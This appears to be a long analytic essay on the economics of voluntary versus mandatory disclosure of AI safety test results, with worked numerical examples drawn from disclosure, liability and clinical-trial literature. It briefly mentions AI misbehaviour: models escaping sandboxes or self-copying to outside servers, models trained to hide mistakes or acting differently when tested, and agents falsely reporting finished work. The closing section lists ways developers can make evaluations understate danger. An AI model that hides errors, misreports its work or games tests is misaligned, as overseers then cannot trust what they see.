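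Suppose a model's hacking ability is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and investors value each point at one unit. A regulator imposes restrictions that cost the developer 80 units if it estimates the ability at 70 or more. A developer whose model scores 90 would get 90 units from investors if it published, but lose 80 to the restrictions, leaving 10. It does better by staying silent, as does every other developer at 70 or above. Developers with weak models also stay silent, as in the ordinary case, so only those between about 47 and 70 publish. The silent developers' models average about 47, so investors value them at that level and the regulator doesn't restrict them.

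Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer with the same structure. A firm's good news pleases investors but makes some other party more likely to act against the firm, and in some outcomes the firm discloses only moderate values.

In this example, about 39% of the silent developers have a model above the danger line and nearly all the rest have one well below it, so the average of 47 describes almost none of them. A regulator that acted on the 39% chance of danger instead of the average could disrupt this arrangement. If it assumed that every silent developer was exactly at 70 and restricted them all, each would do at least as well by publishing. But investors would have to make the same assumption, and they have no obvious reason to settle on 70, whereas with a plain safety score everyone knows which end of the scale is worse.

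Even when claims are hard to check, a firm can be more believable if it addresses investors and competitors at the same time, according to work covered in Verrecchia's survey. Similarly, an AI developer talking privately to investors has reason to exaggerate its model's hacking skills. Making the same claim in public risks attracting the regulator's attention, so investors can take it more seriously.

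Divided audiences matter most for tests of what a model can do. When Anthropic reported a jump in its Mythos model's cyberattack ability before release, governments could treat the announcement as a warning and customers could treat it as an advertisement. Publishing that result doesn't show how Anthropic would handle one that alarmed everybody. Few people in any audience would welcome a finding that a model lies to its users, so silence about that kind of result needs another explanation.

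### Competition on price

In 1998 the National Restaurant Association fought a rule that would make restaurants in Los Angeles County display their hygiene grades. Car dealers had lobbied against inspection and disclosure rules for used cars in the 1970s, and hospitals later opposed compulsory reporting of serious medical errors. If secrecy benefits only the worst firms, it is strange that whole industries defend it. Firms may simply dislike the paperwork, but *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006), which collects these cases, suggests that a good firm may also prefer its customers not to know how good it is.

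Their model has two rival firms whose products differ in quality and in some matter of taste, as two chatbots might differ in style. Customers have different tastes, and some care about extra quality while others just want a product that is good enough. Disclosure is free and truthful. When a firm proves that its product is good, customers who saw the two products as different may start to see them as substitutes. They then compare prices, and both firms have to cut theirs, so a firm with a good product may keep quiet. A firm with a poor product also keeps quiet, because some customers would leave the market if they knew it was poor.

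Suppose two developers each have 100 customers paying $30 a month, and each group prefers its own chatbot's manner. One developer publishes proof that its model is safe enough for office work. Some of the rival's customers think about switching, the rival drops its price to keep them, and the first developer has to cut its price too. It ends up with 110 customers paying $22 each, and its monthly revenue falls from $3,000 to $2,420. The developer would have earned more by staying silent, even though its news was good and publishing it was free.

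Since good and bad firms can both stay silent here, outsiders learn much less from silence than in any economic model where firms withhold only bad results. This result holds only for certain mixes of customers. If most buyers will pay a lot for additional safety, a developer can raise its price by proving its model is safer, which restores the usual pressure to publish. The risk of silence is greater when buyers only want a model to meet some minimum standard.

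Other economists have reached conflicting conclusions about whether competition increases disclosure. Levin and colleagues compared two competing firms with a cartel that controlled both products, and found that the competitors disclosed less. The cartel can raise both prices when one product turns out to be good, so it gains more from the announcement than a competing firm would. They also review work by Board, in which a firm whose product is almost as good as its rival's hides this to avoid a price war, and studies by Dye and Sridhar and by Stivers, in which more competition produces more disclosure.

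A firm that fears helping a rival may still disclose, because the rival also draws conclusions from silence. In one of the models in Verrecchia's survey, a firm learns that demand will be strong. Publishing this would raise its share price but prompt a competitor to expand. Investors and the competitor would both take silence to mean weak demand, so the firm ends up publishing everything it learns. It would have earned more if it could have committed beforehand to publish nothing. A fixed disclosure cost stops unraveling because a firm must pay all of it even when publishing would improve its reputation only slightly. In this model, the harm from competition is smaller when the news is less good, so the firm always gains a little by publishing.

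Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, showed that a firm's incentive to disclose depends heavily on details such as whether rivals compete by setting prices or quantities and whether the private information concerns costs or demand. Smith suggests asking whether good news for the firm is also good news for its rivals. A developer has reason to publish proof that its safeguards work well, because that takes business from competitors. But evidence that customers want a new kind of agent would encourage competitors to build one, so the developer has reason to withhold it. A test report on a new agent can easily contain both kinds of information, and a company that can't separate them may publish neither.

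## The view that disclosure must be required because outsiders bear the harm

Unraveling occurs only if an audience punishes companies for staying silent. Customers usually do so because they would suffer from whatever a company hides. A family that buys a car with bad brakes, for example, will be in the car when the brakes fail. But most of the people a catastrophic AI failure would hurt are not the developer's customers, so they can't punish its silence by refusing to buy.

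Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, formalize the usual assumption that a customer estimates how much uncompensated harm a product will do her and subtracts it from what she will pay. The firm then bears the full cost of its product's dangers, in court or through a lower price, even if no law makes it liable. This gives firms with safe products a reason to prove they are safe. The survey doesn't cover harm to people who aren't customers, or firms that can't pay for the damage they do.

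Suppose a coding agent does $10 of damage a month, on average, to each customer's own files. A safeguard that costs the developer $5 per customer would cut this to $2. Customers who see proof of the safeguard will pay $8 more, so the developer gains $3 by adding it. Now suppose the damage falls on strangers' computers instead. Customers will pay nothing extra for the safeguard, so the developer would lose $5 by adding it, even though it would still prevent $8 of damage.

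Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes the same distinction among AI risks. A developer that stopped its chatbot from making up facts would win customers, so competition pushes every developer to try. Work on preventing rare disasters does not reliably bring that advantage. One of Trout's examples of such a disaster is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

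An engineered pandemic could kill customers as well as outsiders. But a customer can't protect herself from it by cancelling her subscription, so even a selfish and well-informed one has little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to cause it. Harm affects the price only if she can avoid it by not buying.

### The threshold when customers have little at stake

When publishing costs c and the audience weight is s, developers publish only scores above 2c/s. Suppose that each point of safety prevents one unit of harm. If customers could avoid all of that harm by not buying, they would pay one unit more per point, and s would be 1. If they could avoid only a fifth of it and didn't care about the rest, s would be 0.2. With a disclosure cost of 10, the results are:

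| Audience weight (s) | Lowest score published | Developers who publish | Outsiders' estimate of a silent developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 60% | 20 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 20% | 40 |
| 0.2 | 100 | none | 50 |

In the last row, a developer with a perfect result of 100 would raise outsiders' estimate by 50 points and earn 10 by publishing, which is exactly what publishing costs. No developer gains by publishing, so outsiders learn nothing from silence, even if they know that every developer has a result. When a danger hardly affects customers, a tiny cost is enough to stop every developer from publishing. With s at 0.02, a cost of 1 is enough.

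A legal duty to publish would reveal all the scores, but it may cost more than it saves. If 100 developers each pay 10 units to comply, the rule costs 1,000. Its benefit is the harm that outsiders prevent once they know the scores. About ten of the developers will score below 10. If warning outsiders about each of these developers prevents 150 units of harm, the rule saves 1,500, but if each warning prevents only 50, the rule saves 500, half of what it costs.

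Making audiences care more is an alternative to a legal duty to disclose, but it is least effective at getting the worst results disclosed. Even if s rose to 2, developers with results below 10 would stay silent.

### Who else might care

Other people's opinions can also affect a developer's income, and these effects add up. If insurers and potential recruits each add 0.1 to s, it rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the threshold falls from 100 to 50.

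AI researchers are scarce, and in California, where many of them work, a contract can't stop them from joining a competitor. Trout points to the employees who threatened to leave OpenAI when its board tried to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive. Employees could use the same leverage over safety. Publishing a bad result matters more to people deciding whether to join, since current staff may already know about it.

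Some customers will pay more for a product that does less harm to strangers, and economists have tried to measure how much more. A government is a natural customer of this kind because the strangers are its citizens. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, want large buyers to set standards for AI, as the American military does for its suppliers. If a defence ministry will buy only from developers that show their test results, every developer that wants the contract has a financial reason to make its AI safer. A regulator could have a similar effect by letting developers release a model sooner when they have better evidence that it is safe.

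Tomei and colleagues describe AI risk as a market failure in which firms neither measure the risks they run nor price the harm they impose on others. They value a project at its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, calculated as the investor's risk aversion multiplied by the standard deviation of returns. With an expected return of $100 million, a standard deviation of $40 million and a risk aversion of 0.5, the project is worth $80 million. If it also exposes strangers to $30 million of expected harm, it is still worth $80 million to the investor. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the formula omits such harm unless someone adds it. They think standardised disclosure would help insurers, auditors, buyers and investors act on AI risk, but they do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

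Investors can lose money when a company harms outsiders. BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a case Tomei and colleagues use, cost the company $65 billion in clean-up and legal settlements, and its market value fell by 55%. BP's investors had reason to care about the harm because the law made the company pay and it had enough money to do so. Even then, the pressure for fuller disclosure that Tomei and colleagues describe came after the spill.

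### When the damage exceeds what the firm owns

Liability is the usual legal means of charging a company for harm to strangers. Its effect on disclosure is indirect. A developer that loses a lawsuit owes the same damages whatever outsiders believed about its model beforehand, but investors and insurers who expect to share the bill have a reason to ask about safety now. (Customers may have less reason to ask, since in a model by Polinsky and Shavell those who expect full compensation don't care about the risk.)

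A company can't pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observed that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. He gave the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on safety.

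Suppose a developer worth $20 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $20 million, or 2% of the total. A safeguard that halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected damage but save the developer only $10 million. If the safeguard costs $50 million, the developer won't buy it. Its investors' losses are capped in the same way, so they have just as little reason to demand proof of safety.

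Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. If the same safeguard cost $15 million, a developer liable for all accidents would still refuse to buy it, because it would save only $10 million. Under a negligence rule, the developer would buy the safeguard, because doing so would save it the whole $20 million. But a court has to know what precautions the developer took, which is hard when its testing is secret. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that careful developers should therefore want to document their work, because good records reduce their exposure to lawsuits. Kolt and colleagues list legal liability among the reasons to stay silent. Both can be right, because records help a developer in court if they show good safeguards but hurt it if they show that it ignored a warning.

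The extent of the problem in AI depends on the size of the company and of the disaster. Trout asked which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one firm. From mid-2025 figures, he concluded that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft easily could, and that many start-ups might not. He also doubted that insolvency was the main problem. Owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its assets, and Trout did not expect Altman or Elon Musk to act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. He gave more weight to the race for customers and to developers' belief that the winner may decide humanity's future.

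But Trout bases the threshold on what insurers can pay, and a disaster could do far more damage than that. All American property and casualty insurers together had about $1.1 trillion in spare capital, so the trillion-dollar disaster in the example would use up nearly all of it. No court could collect damages after a disaster that killed everyone.

Insurance could make a developer pay for more of the risk in advance, through its premiums. But a firm has little reason to buy cover for damage it could never pay for itself. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would go towards losses that would otherwise fall on victims. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes compulsory insurance on the model of nuclear power, with the developer liable up to a limit whether or not it was careless. Kierans and colleagues point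 out that the American cap on nuclear liability limits what operators pay without limiting the damage an accident can do.

Actual cover is far smaller. OpenAI had insured itself for up to $300 million against emerging AI risks, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Insurance Journal (2025), though one source put the figure much lower. It had raised $60 billion from investors (Semafor, *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims*, 2025). A year later, Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). By then, Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, had described insurers as pulling back from AI altogether. An insurer that excludes a danger from its policies has no reason to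 ask about it, so it adds nothing to s for that danger.

### Information that helps everyone

Safety information is also a public good, because people can use it without paying and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Suppose a developer discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. Publishing this would cost the developer 10 and earn it 2 in goodwill. Four rivals use the same method, and the warning would save each rival's customers 5 and save a government drafting test rules 15. Everyone else would gain 35 in total, but the developer would lose 8, so it keeps the discovery to itself.

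The warning would also change what outsiders think of the four rivals, who may have the same problem and have said nothing. Coffee made a similar point about company accounts, but AI developers have an extra reason to keep quiet. Trout notes that one serious accident could damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island reactor accident did for nuclear power. A frank report of a near miss could do similar damage on a smaller scale, so rivals would not welcome it.

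Kolt and colleagues' rule that only developers who contribute information may receive it deals with part of this problem by giving developers a reason to trade warnings with each other. It gives them no reason to warn governments or the public, who have no warnings to offer in return. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they report in good faith. To protect reputations, reports could go to other developers and outside experts without the company's name, though governments able to keep the reports secure would see the name. Anonymity would make companies more willing to share a bad result, but most readers could no longer hold the result against the company responsible.

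If a law requires every developer to disclose, none has to fear being the only one to admit problems. This may help explain why a developer would ask for such a law. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, reported that in November 2026 Anthropic called for mandatory checks on AI.

### Who should decide what stays secret

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) makes the most direct argument against leaving disclosure to companies. Its main examples are systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. An employer buys the screening software, but the applicants it wrongly rejects have no part in the sale. Cofone and Strandburg treat companies that make such decisions as agents of the public, because the law gives these companies duties, such as not discriminating, and the public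 can't see how well they fulfill those duties. Disclosure exposes a company to lawsuits, bad publicity and competition, while much of the benefit goes to other people, so the company will tend to exaggerate the dangers of disclosure even when some of its worries are genuine.

They propose demanding information in stages. Companies would first report error rates, which reveal little that a competitor could use. If the errors fell much more heavily on one group, the company would have to explain why or disclose more. Applied to frontier AI, a regulator might start with how often a model escaped its sandbox and ask for the underlying records only if the rate was high. Staged disclosure is harder to apply here than in hiring, because a regulator can count wrongly rejected applicants but has no comparable record of catastrophes that haven't happened.

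The AI Disclosures Project, a research group at the Social Science Research Council, wants to extend the existing reporting system for investors. In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, its directors, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), argue that the danger comes from companies' pursuit of profit and market share, not from a runaway machine. They would make large private companies meet the standards for public ones, have the securities regulator define which AI incidents a company must report, add those incidents and AI risks to existing filings, and prosecute firms that mislead.

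Their test for what to disclose is whether an investor would care. That covers a failure that drives away customers or brings a large lawsuit, but it works poorly for harm to outsiders, because investors may not care about a danger the company will never have to pay for. Kolt and colleagues instead start from what governments need to know, so their scheme covers evidence that a model could help make a biological weapon, whether or not it would move the share price.

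### Whether anyone can act on it

The main objection to all these proposals is that disclosing a danger doesn't remove it. Cofone and Strandburg assume that disclosure to the public or an oversight body leads to accountability, but they call ensuring this a separate, complex problem. People living near a leaking chemical plant can move away or sue, while someone who reads that a model could help start a pandemic can do little except tell a politician.

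Kolt and colleagues accept much of this. A government office that receives reports needs to keep them secure, understand them, have the legal authority and resources to respond, and be independent enough to use its powers impartially. They say governments still have to build this combination. An office without experts might stop the wrong model, while one with experts but no legal powers could prepare hospitals for an attack but could not delay a model's release.

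Supporters of mandatory disclosure can answer that legislators rarely give a regulator the power to stop a release before they have seen evidence of a danger. That is a good reason to begin with reporting, provided someone is ready to ask for that power if the reports reveal one. But once a regulator can stop a release, a developer has more to lose from a bad test result and may prefer not to run the test.

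## The view that required disclosure makes firms test less

A developer can avoid a duty to publish test results by not running the test. Avoiding a test for this reason, or for fear of liability, is called strategic ignorance. People who hold this view accept that mandatory disclosure reveals more of what developers know, but they worry that it will also lead developers to test less.

### An example

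Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe, with a score of 100, or unsafe, with a score of 0. A test shows which it is. Each developer's cost of testing is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Outsiders can't see a developer's cost or whether it has tested. A developer earns one unit for each point in outsiders' estimate of its model's score.

Under voluntary disclosure, developers publish good results and withhold bad ones, and outsiders can't tell a developer that is withholding a bad result from one that hasn't tested. Outsiders therefore value any silent developer at about 41. A test has an even chance of raising a developer's earnings from 41 to 100 and otherwise leaves them unchanged, so it is worth about 29 on average. The 29 in every 100 developers who can test for less than that do so. About 15 of them publish good news. The other 15 or so stay silent, as do the 71 who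 never tested, and the average value of this silent group is about 41, which matches the outsiders' estimate.

If t is the share of developers who test, a silent developer is worth N = 50(1 − t)/(1 − t/2) on average. Among developers who test, the one with the highest cost just breaks even, so t = (100 − N)/200. Combining the two equations gives t² − 2t + ½ = 0, so t = 1 − √½, or about 0.29.

Now suppose a law requires developers to publish whatever they find, and the government can tell who has tested. Outsiders then know that a silent developer hasn't tested, so they value it at 50. Testing would give the developer an even chance of being valued at 100 or 0, which also averages 50. Since paying for a test brings no gain on average, no developer tests, and outsiders learn neither good results nor bad ones.

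| Rule | Developers who test, out of 100 | Good results published | Bad results published | Total spent on tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | 29 | 15 | 0 | 430 |
| Mandatory disclosure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mandatory disclosure and compulsory testing | 100 | 50 | 50 | 5,000 |

Testing stops completely only because each extra point in outsiders' estimate adds the same amount to a developer's earnings. If the biggest customers deal only with developers whose models they know to be safe, earnings rise faster near the top of the scale, and testing raises a developer's average earnings. Suppose a developer earns the square of outsiders' estimate, divided by 100. Under mandatory disclosure, an untested developer then earns 25, while a tested one earns either 100 or 0, for an average of 50. A quarter of developers test, compared with about 43% under voluntary disclosure. The law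 still reduces testing, but some bad results become public.

### Polinsky and Shavell's model

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the fullest account of this problem. In its model, each firm sells a different product, which does an unknown amount of harm to its buyers. A firm can pay to find out how much harm its product does and can prove what it finds, for example by having an independent body vouch for the results. Customers reduce what they are willing to pay by the amount of harm they expect, and the firm then sets its price.

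A firm that hasn't tested would like to prove that it hasn't, so that no one suspects it of hiding something. Polinsky and Shavell assume that it can't, because an auditor it hired could not rule out a secret test. They also assume that the government can find out whether a firm has tested, since it can demand documents and make people testify under oath. They admit some tension between these assumptions.

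Firms test more under voluntary disclosure partly because they can hide a bad result. In the example with 100 developers, a hidden bad result is worth 41 instead of 0, and half of results are bad, so this adds about 21 to the value of a test. Suspicion of silent firms also lowers the value of an untested developer from 50 to 41. Testing gives a developer a chance to escape that suspicion, which adds nearly 9 and brings the total to 29.

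Two of Polinsky and Shavell's examples show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off. In dollar terms, a product is worth $7 to one customer in ten and $5 to the rest, costs nothing to make, and does either $4 or $6 of harm. Half of firms can test for 20 cents per potential customer, and the other half for $1.

If three in four products do $6 of harm, a test is worth 17.5 cents to a firm that must publish the result and nearly 22 cents to a firm that is allowed to withhold it. Under mandatory disclosure, no firm tests, and only the customers who value the product most buy it. Under voluntary disclosure, firms with cheap tests run them, and those that find their product is the less harmful kind publish the result and sell to everyone. Society gains about 16 cents per potential customer under voluntary disclosure, compared with 15 cents under mandatory disclosure.

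If only one product in five does $6 of harm, the firms with cheap tests run them whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary. Mandatory disclosure is then better, by 79 cents to 70, because under voluntary disclosure the firms that find $6 of harm say nothing, and many customers buy a product that harms them more than it is worth to them.

In the first example, the whole advantage of voluntary disclosure comes from good results. The additional tests also produce bad results, but customers never see them.

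### Whether firms test too much

Golding (1982) had already linked disclosure to testing in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, which modelled firms whose tests sometimes fail, so that a firm with a bad result can label its product "quality unknown". When testing was costly, firms never tested too little and sometimes tested too much, for the same reason Jovanovic gave for excessive disclosure. In the example with 100 developers, the 29 who test spend about 430 units in total without raising outsiders' average estimate, so the money is wasted unless somebody makes a better decision as a result.

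In *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1984), Matthews and Postlewaite studied the case in which testing is free. In the example, every developer would take a free test under voluntary disclosure, because a good result always helps and the developer can withhold a bad one. But outsiders would then know that every developer had a result, and would take silence as proof of danger. Under mandatory disclosure, a developer would gain nothing from even a free test. A law requiring disclosure could therefore leave outsiders knowing less than they would without one.

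Polinsky and Shavell say that Farrell, in *Voluntary disclosure* (1985), and Shavell, in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), both recognized that people gather more information when they can keep it to themselves. Shavell thought this led to too much effort, and favoured making sellers disclose. He was more lenient with buyers, who may need the right to keep quiet. For instance, a company would have little reason to look for oil under other people's land if it had to report a find before making an offer. Polinsky and Shavell added that a seller's extra tests can be worth their cost to society even when the bad results stay hidden.

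### Liability for harm

Polinsky and Shavell also considered strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm its products do whether or not it was careless. Customers who expect full compensation don't mind how dangerous a product is, so publishing a test result doesn't affect sales, and requiring disclosure makes no difference. A firm still has a reason to test, because it learns how much it will owe. If it finds that its product does $6 of harm instead of $4, it raises the price, and the customers who value the product least stop buying, even if they never see the test result.

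The argument changes slightly if customers can protect themselves, as patients can by taking a drug only with meals. The firm then gains by publishing even bad results, because careful customers are harmed less and it pays less compensation.

Polinsky and Shavell found that mandatory disclosure discourages testing under a negligence rule, where a careful firm owes nothing, just as it does when there is no liability. But they assumed that a firm chooses its precautions before it learns how harmful its product is, so a bad test result can't make it look careless. AI developers usually test a model before deciding whether to release it, so one that finds a danger and releases the model anyway is easier to sue than one that never tested.

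Liability can therefore discourage testing even without a disclosure law. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that companies have sometimes lost in court because of their own internal messages about risks, and predicts that companies will avoid writing down dangers unless required to. It proposes requiring records and opening them to outside scrutiny so that courts can judge how well a developer managed its risks. Kierans and colleagues credit the rules for nuclear power with preventing what they call "strategic overlooking" of this kind. If records were required, a developer without any would have to explain why.

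### When strangers bear the harm

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the product's potential buyers are also the people it might harm. If an AI model mainly endangers people other than its customers, customers will pay little for proof that it is safe, so developers have little reason to test it. Reducing the audience weight from 1 to 0.2 lowers the share of developers who would test under voluntary disclosure from 29% to about 5%.

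A duty to publish need not discourage developers from testing if customers ignore both good and bad news about safety. Suppose customers don't care about the danger, but a test is worth 30 to the developer for other reasons, such as finding faults before release. Thirty developers in 100 will then test whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary. Under mandatory disclosure, the 15 who find a danger have to publish it, so outsiders are better informed.

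Required disclosure again discourages testing if someone other than customers reacts to the results. Suppose a regulator delays the release of any model with a published bad result, which costs the developer 40. Half of results are bad, so the expected penalty for testing is 20, and a test is now worth only 10. Ten developers test, and five of them find and disclose a dangerous model. Under voluntary disclosure, 30 would still have tested and 15 would have found a danger, but none of those 15 would have disclosed it.

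Whether strangers are safer under the voluntary rule depends on what those 15 developers do about the dangers they found. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms can't change their products after testing them, but an AI developer can retrain a model or add safeguards. If the regulator makes sure that all five published dangers are fixed, voluntary disclosure protects strangers better only if more than five of the 15 silent developers fix theirs unprompted. The case for letting developers keep quiet therefore depends on what they do when they privately learn of a danger to other people, and no longer on the good news that customers would miss.

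Schweizer (2017), in *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure*, describes a case in which a party gathers more information under mandatory disclosure than under voluntary disclosure, the reverse of the usual ranking. This happens when the party gathers information before negotiating a contract and the information directly benefits only the other side. Even under mandatory disclosure, the party gathers less than would be best. Strangers at risk from AI need the information, like the other side in that case, but they have no contract to negotiate, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

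### How strictly to enforce the rule

The examples so far assume that a disclosure law works perfectly. In 2007, the United States began requiring companies and researchers to report the results of clinical trials. Patel (2021) found that they reported fewer than half of the results on time and never reported nearly a third, and attributed this partly to weak enforcement. Regulators could inspect more often and fine more heavily, but that also affects how much firms test.

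*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) models a firm that decides whether to test its product, where the test may be inconclusive. If the firm reports nothing, an agency examines the product and may find a flaw. If the firm already knew about the flaw, the agency fines it. A higher fine makes firms more honest about bad results, but it also makes testing less attractive to a firm that might hide a bad result.

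More frequent detection also makes customers trust a product more when an agency examines it and finds nothing wrong, even if its maker never tested it. A firm can then get some of the benefits of a good test without paying for one.

An example from Dahm and colleagues shows that a slightly larger fine can stop a firm from testing. A product has a 75% chance of being good, a test has a 75% chance of revealing whether it is, and the agency detects 2.5% of flaws. If testing is cheap, a fine of 23 times the profit on a product known to be good makes the firm test and report everything. Social welfare is then 0.97 on their scale, compared with 0.91 when nobody enforces the disclosure rule. If testing costs nearly twice as much, the same fine stops the firm from testing at all, and welfare is 0.85. A fine of 21 times that profit keeps the firm testing and makes it report 96% of bad results, which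 raises welfare to 0.90.

No regulator knows a firm's profits and testing costs well enough to choose 21 over 23. Still, the example shows that a harsher penalty for hiding results can fail to leave the public better informed. When testing is expensive, tolerating a little concealment may be better.

Dahm and colleagues assume that profits rise steeply with customers' confidence, and cite evidence that the most successful tenth of new drugs accounted for 52% of the total value of new drugs. Without that assumption, firms that have to report honestly would not test, however little testing cost. The same is true of a developer that expects to lose more from a bad result than it would gain from a good one, and stricter enforcement can only reduce its testing.

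### Registers of tests

A register records that a test is taking place, whatever the result. British law has required drug companies to register their clinical trials since 28 April 2026, according to Sense about Science's *The AllTrials Campaign*. A register makes it easy to notice when a result is missing, but it also lets a firm show that it never ran a test.

Suppose a test costs each developer 40. If outsiders expect developers to test, they assume a silent developer got a bad result and value it at 0. A test then has an even chance of raising that value to 100, so it is worth 50 and every developer tests. If outsiders expect nobody to test, they value a silent developer at 50. A test then has an even chance of raising that value from 50 to 100, so it is worth only 25 and nobody tests. Either expectation is self-fulfilling. With a compulsory register, an untested developer can use its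 empty entry to prove that it hasn't tested, so outsiders value it at 50. Testing would also yield 50 on average, so it gains the developer nothing and nobody tests.

Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, compared registers with databases in which drug companies can post full results. They found that companies have no reason to use a voluntary register, since registering a trial only makes a missing result look more suspicious. A compulsory register reduces testing and still lets companies hide bad results among inconclusive ones. Adding a database prevents this hiding, because a company whose trial was inconclusive will post the details to prove it, and readers can assume the worst of any company that doesn't. Doctors then know about every trial and its outcome, but companies run fewer trials than they would with no rules.

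The best policy in their model is a voluntary database with no register, provided readers are sceptical enough. Readers assume that every company has run a trial and that one with nothing in the database is hiding a bad result. Companies run more trials to avoid that suspicion. But readers need to know a good deal about each company's incentives to draw this inference. If doctors simply rely on published results, the database has no effect, and the choice is between many trials with only the good results published and fewer trials with all results published.

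In that case, Dahm and colleagues lean towards the compulsory register and database, because companies drop trials of drugs that people already feel fairly sure are good or bad, and keep testing those with the most uncertain prospects. The rules also discourage trials that companies run mainly to get doctors to prescribe a drug. If AI worked the same way, developers would stop testing what everyone already believed about a model before they stopped investigating what was still unknown.

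When an evaluator inside an AI company confirms that a test never took place, outsiders stop suspecting the developer of hiding the result, and that suspicion might have made it test. A register has the same drawback. A promised schedule of tests avoids the problem, because a missing test then shows that the developer broke its promise.

### Reasons to test anyway

The usual reply is that AI developers test models to find out whether they work, not just to impress outsiders. A coding agent that deletes customers' files or falsely reports that it has finished a job is a bad product, and its developer needs to know before customers do. Developers may also test because they fear an accident that would ruin them. Even without formal tests, staff who work with a model every day will notice some of its failings.

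Regulators and rivals also give developers reasons to test. Charnock and colleagues, in a paper on models that companies use internally, note that developers want to assure policymakers that they are measuring and reducing catastrophic risks, and may want to be known as the most responsible in the industry. A developer that has avoided testing can't offer much assurance.

The table uses the first example again, with an audience weight of 1 and costs from 0 to 100, and adds a private benefit that each developer gets from testing, whatever the result.

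| Private benefit of a test | Developers who test under voluntary disclosure | Outsiders' estimate of a silent developer under that rule | Developers who test under mandatory disclosure | Dangerous models published under mandatory disclosure, per 100 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 41 | 0% | 0 |
| 30 | 68% | 24 | 30% | 15 |
| 50 | 100% | 0 | 50% | 25 |
| 100 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 50 |

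When the benefit is 100, every developer tests under either rule, so the objection to mandatory disclosure does not apply. At 30, mandatory disclosure cuts testing by more than half but reveals 15 dangerous models, while voluntary disclosure reveals none. At 50, voluntary disclosure works better. Because every developer tests, sceptical outsiders can treat silence as proof of danger and identify all 50 dangerous models, whereas under mandatory disclosure half of developers avoid disclosure by not testing. This result depends on outsiders caring a great deal and reasoning perfectly about silence.

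Developers benefit more from testing for some dangers than for others. Checking that an agent completes its tasks honestly improves the product. Checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon does little for ordinary customers, and the fear of being sued adds less incentive than it should, because a developer can't lose more than it is worth. The reply that developers have their own reasons to test is therefore stronger for faults that customers would notice than for catastrophic misuse, where outsiders most need the results.

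These economic models also assume that a test either happens or doesn't, and that a conclusive result is true. But AI models may behave differently when they are being tested, so a developer may need many attempts to learn anything. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that there is a lot of room for game theory designed for AI evaluations, which it expects to differ in some ways from other kinds of testing. Until that work exists, the economics is a better guide to the direction of a disclosure rule's effect on developers than to its size.

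### Making the test compulsory

If developers avoid tests because they would have to publish the results, the law can also require the tests, as some AI rules now do. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could regulate testing perfectly. They doubt it can, because regulators don't know what each test would cost or which ones are worth running.

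A company can comply fully with a safety rule and still avoid learning about a danger closely related to the one it tested. American bicycle makers must test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but they don't have to test them with a heavier one or check how long the cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but they don't have to check whether the smoke is poisonous.

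Compulsory testing also costs more. In the first example, testing all 100 developers costs 5,000 units and finds 50 dangerous models, or 100 units for each one found. That is worth spending if the danger is a pandemic, but not if it is an occasional rude answer. Golding found that compulsory testing could raise or lower welfare for a similar reason. Firms make better products when they know that a test will reveal the quality, but welfare rises only if this improvement is worth more than the cost of all the tests.

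Companies can comply with a disclosure requirement without trying hard to find dangers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways a developer could make a model look less dangerous than it is, such as putting little effort into drawing out the model's abilities, giving outside testers a weaker version, or having them test a version trained to refuse dangerous requests. The developer could truthfully publish the results of any of these tests.

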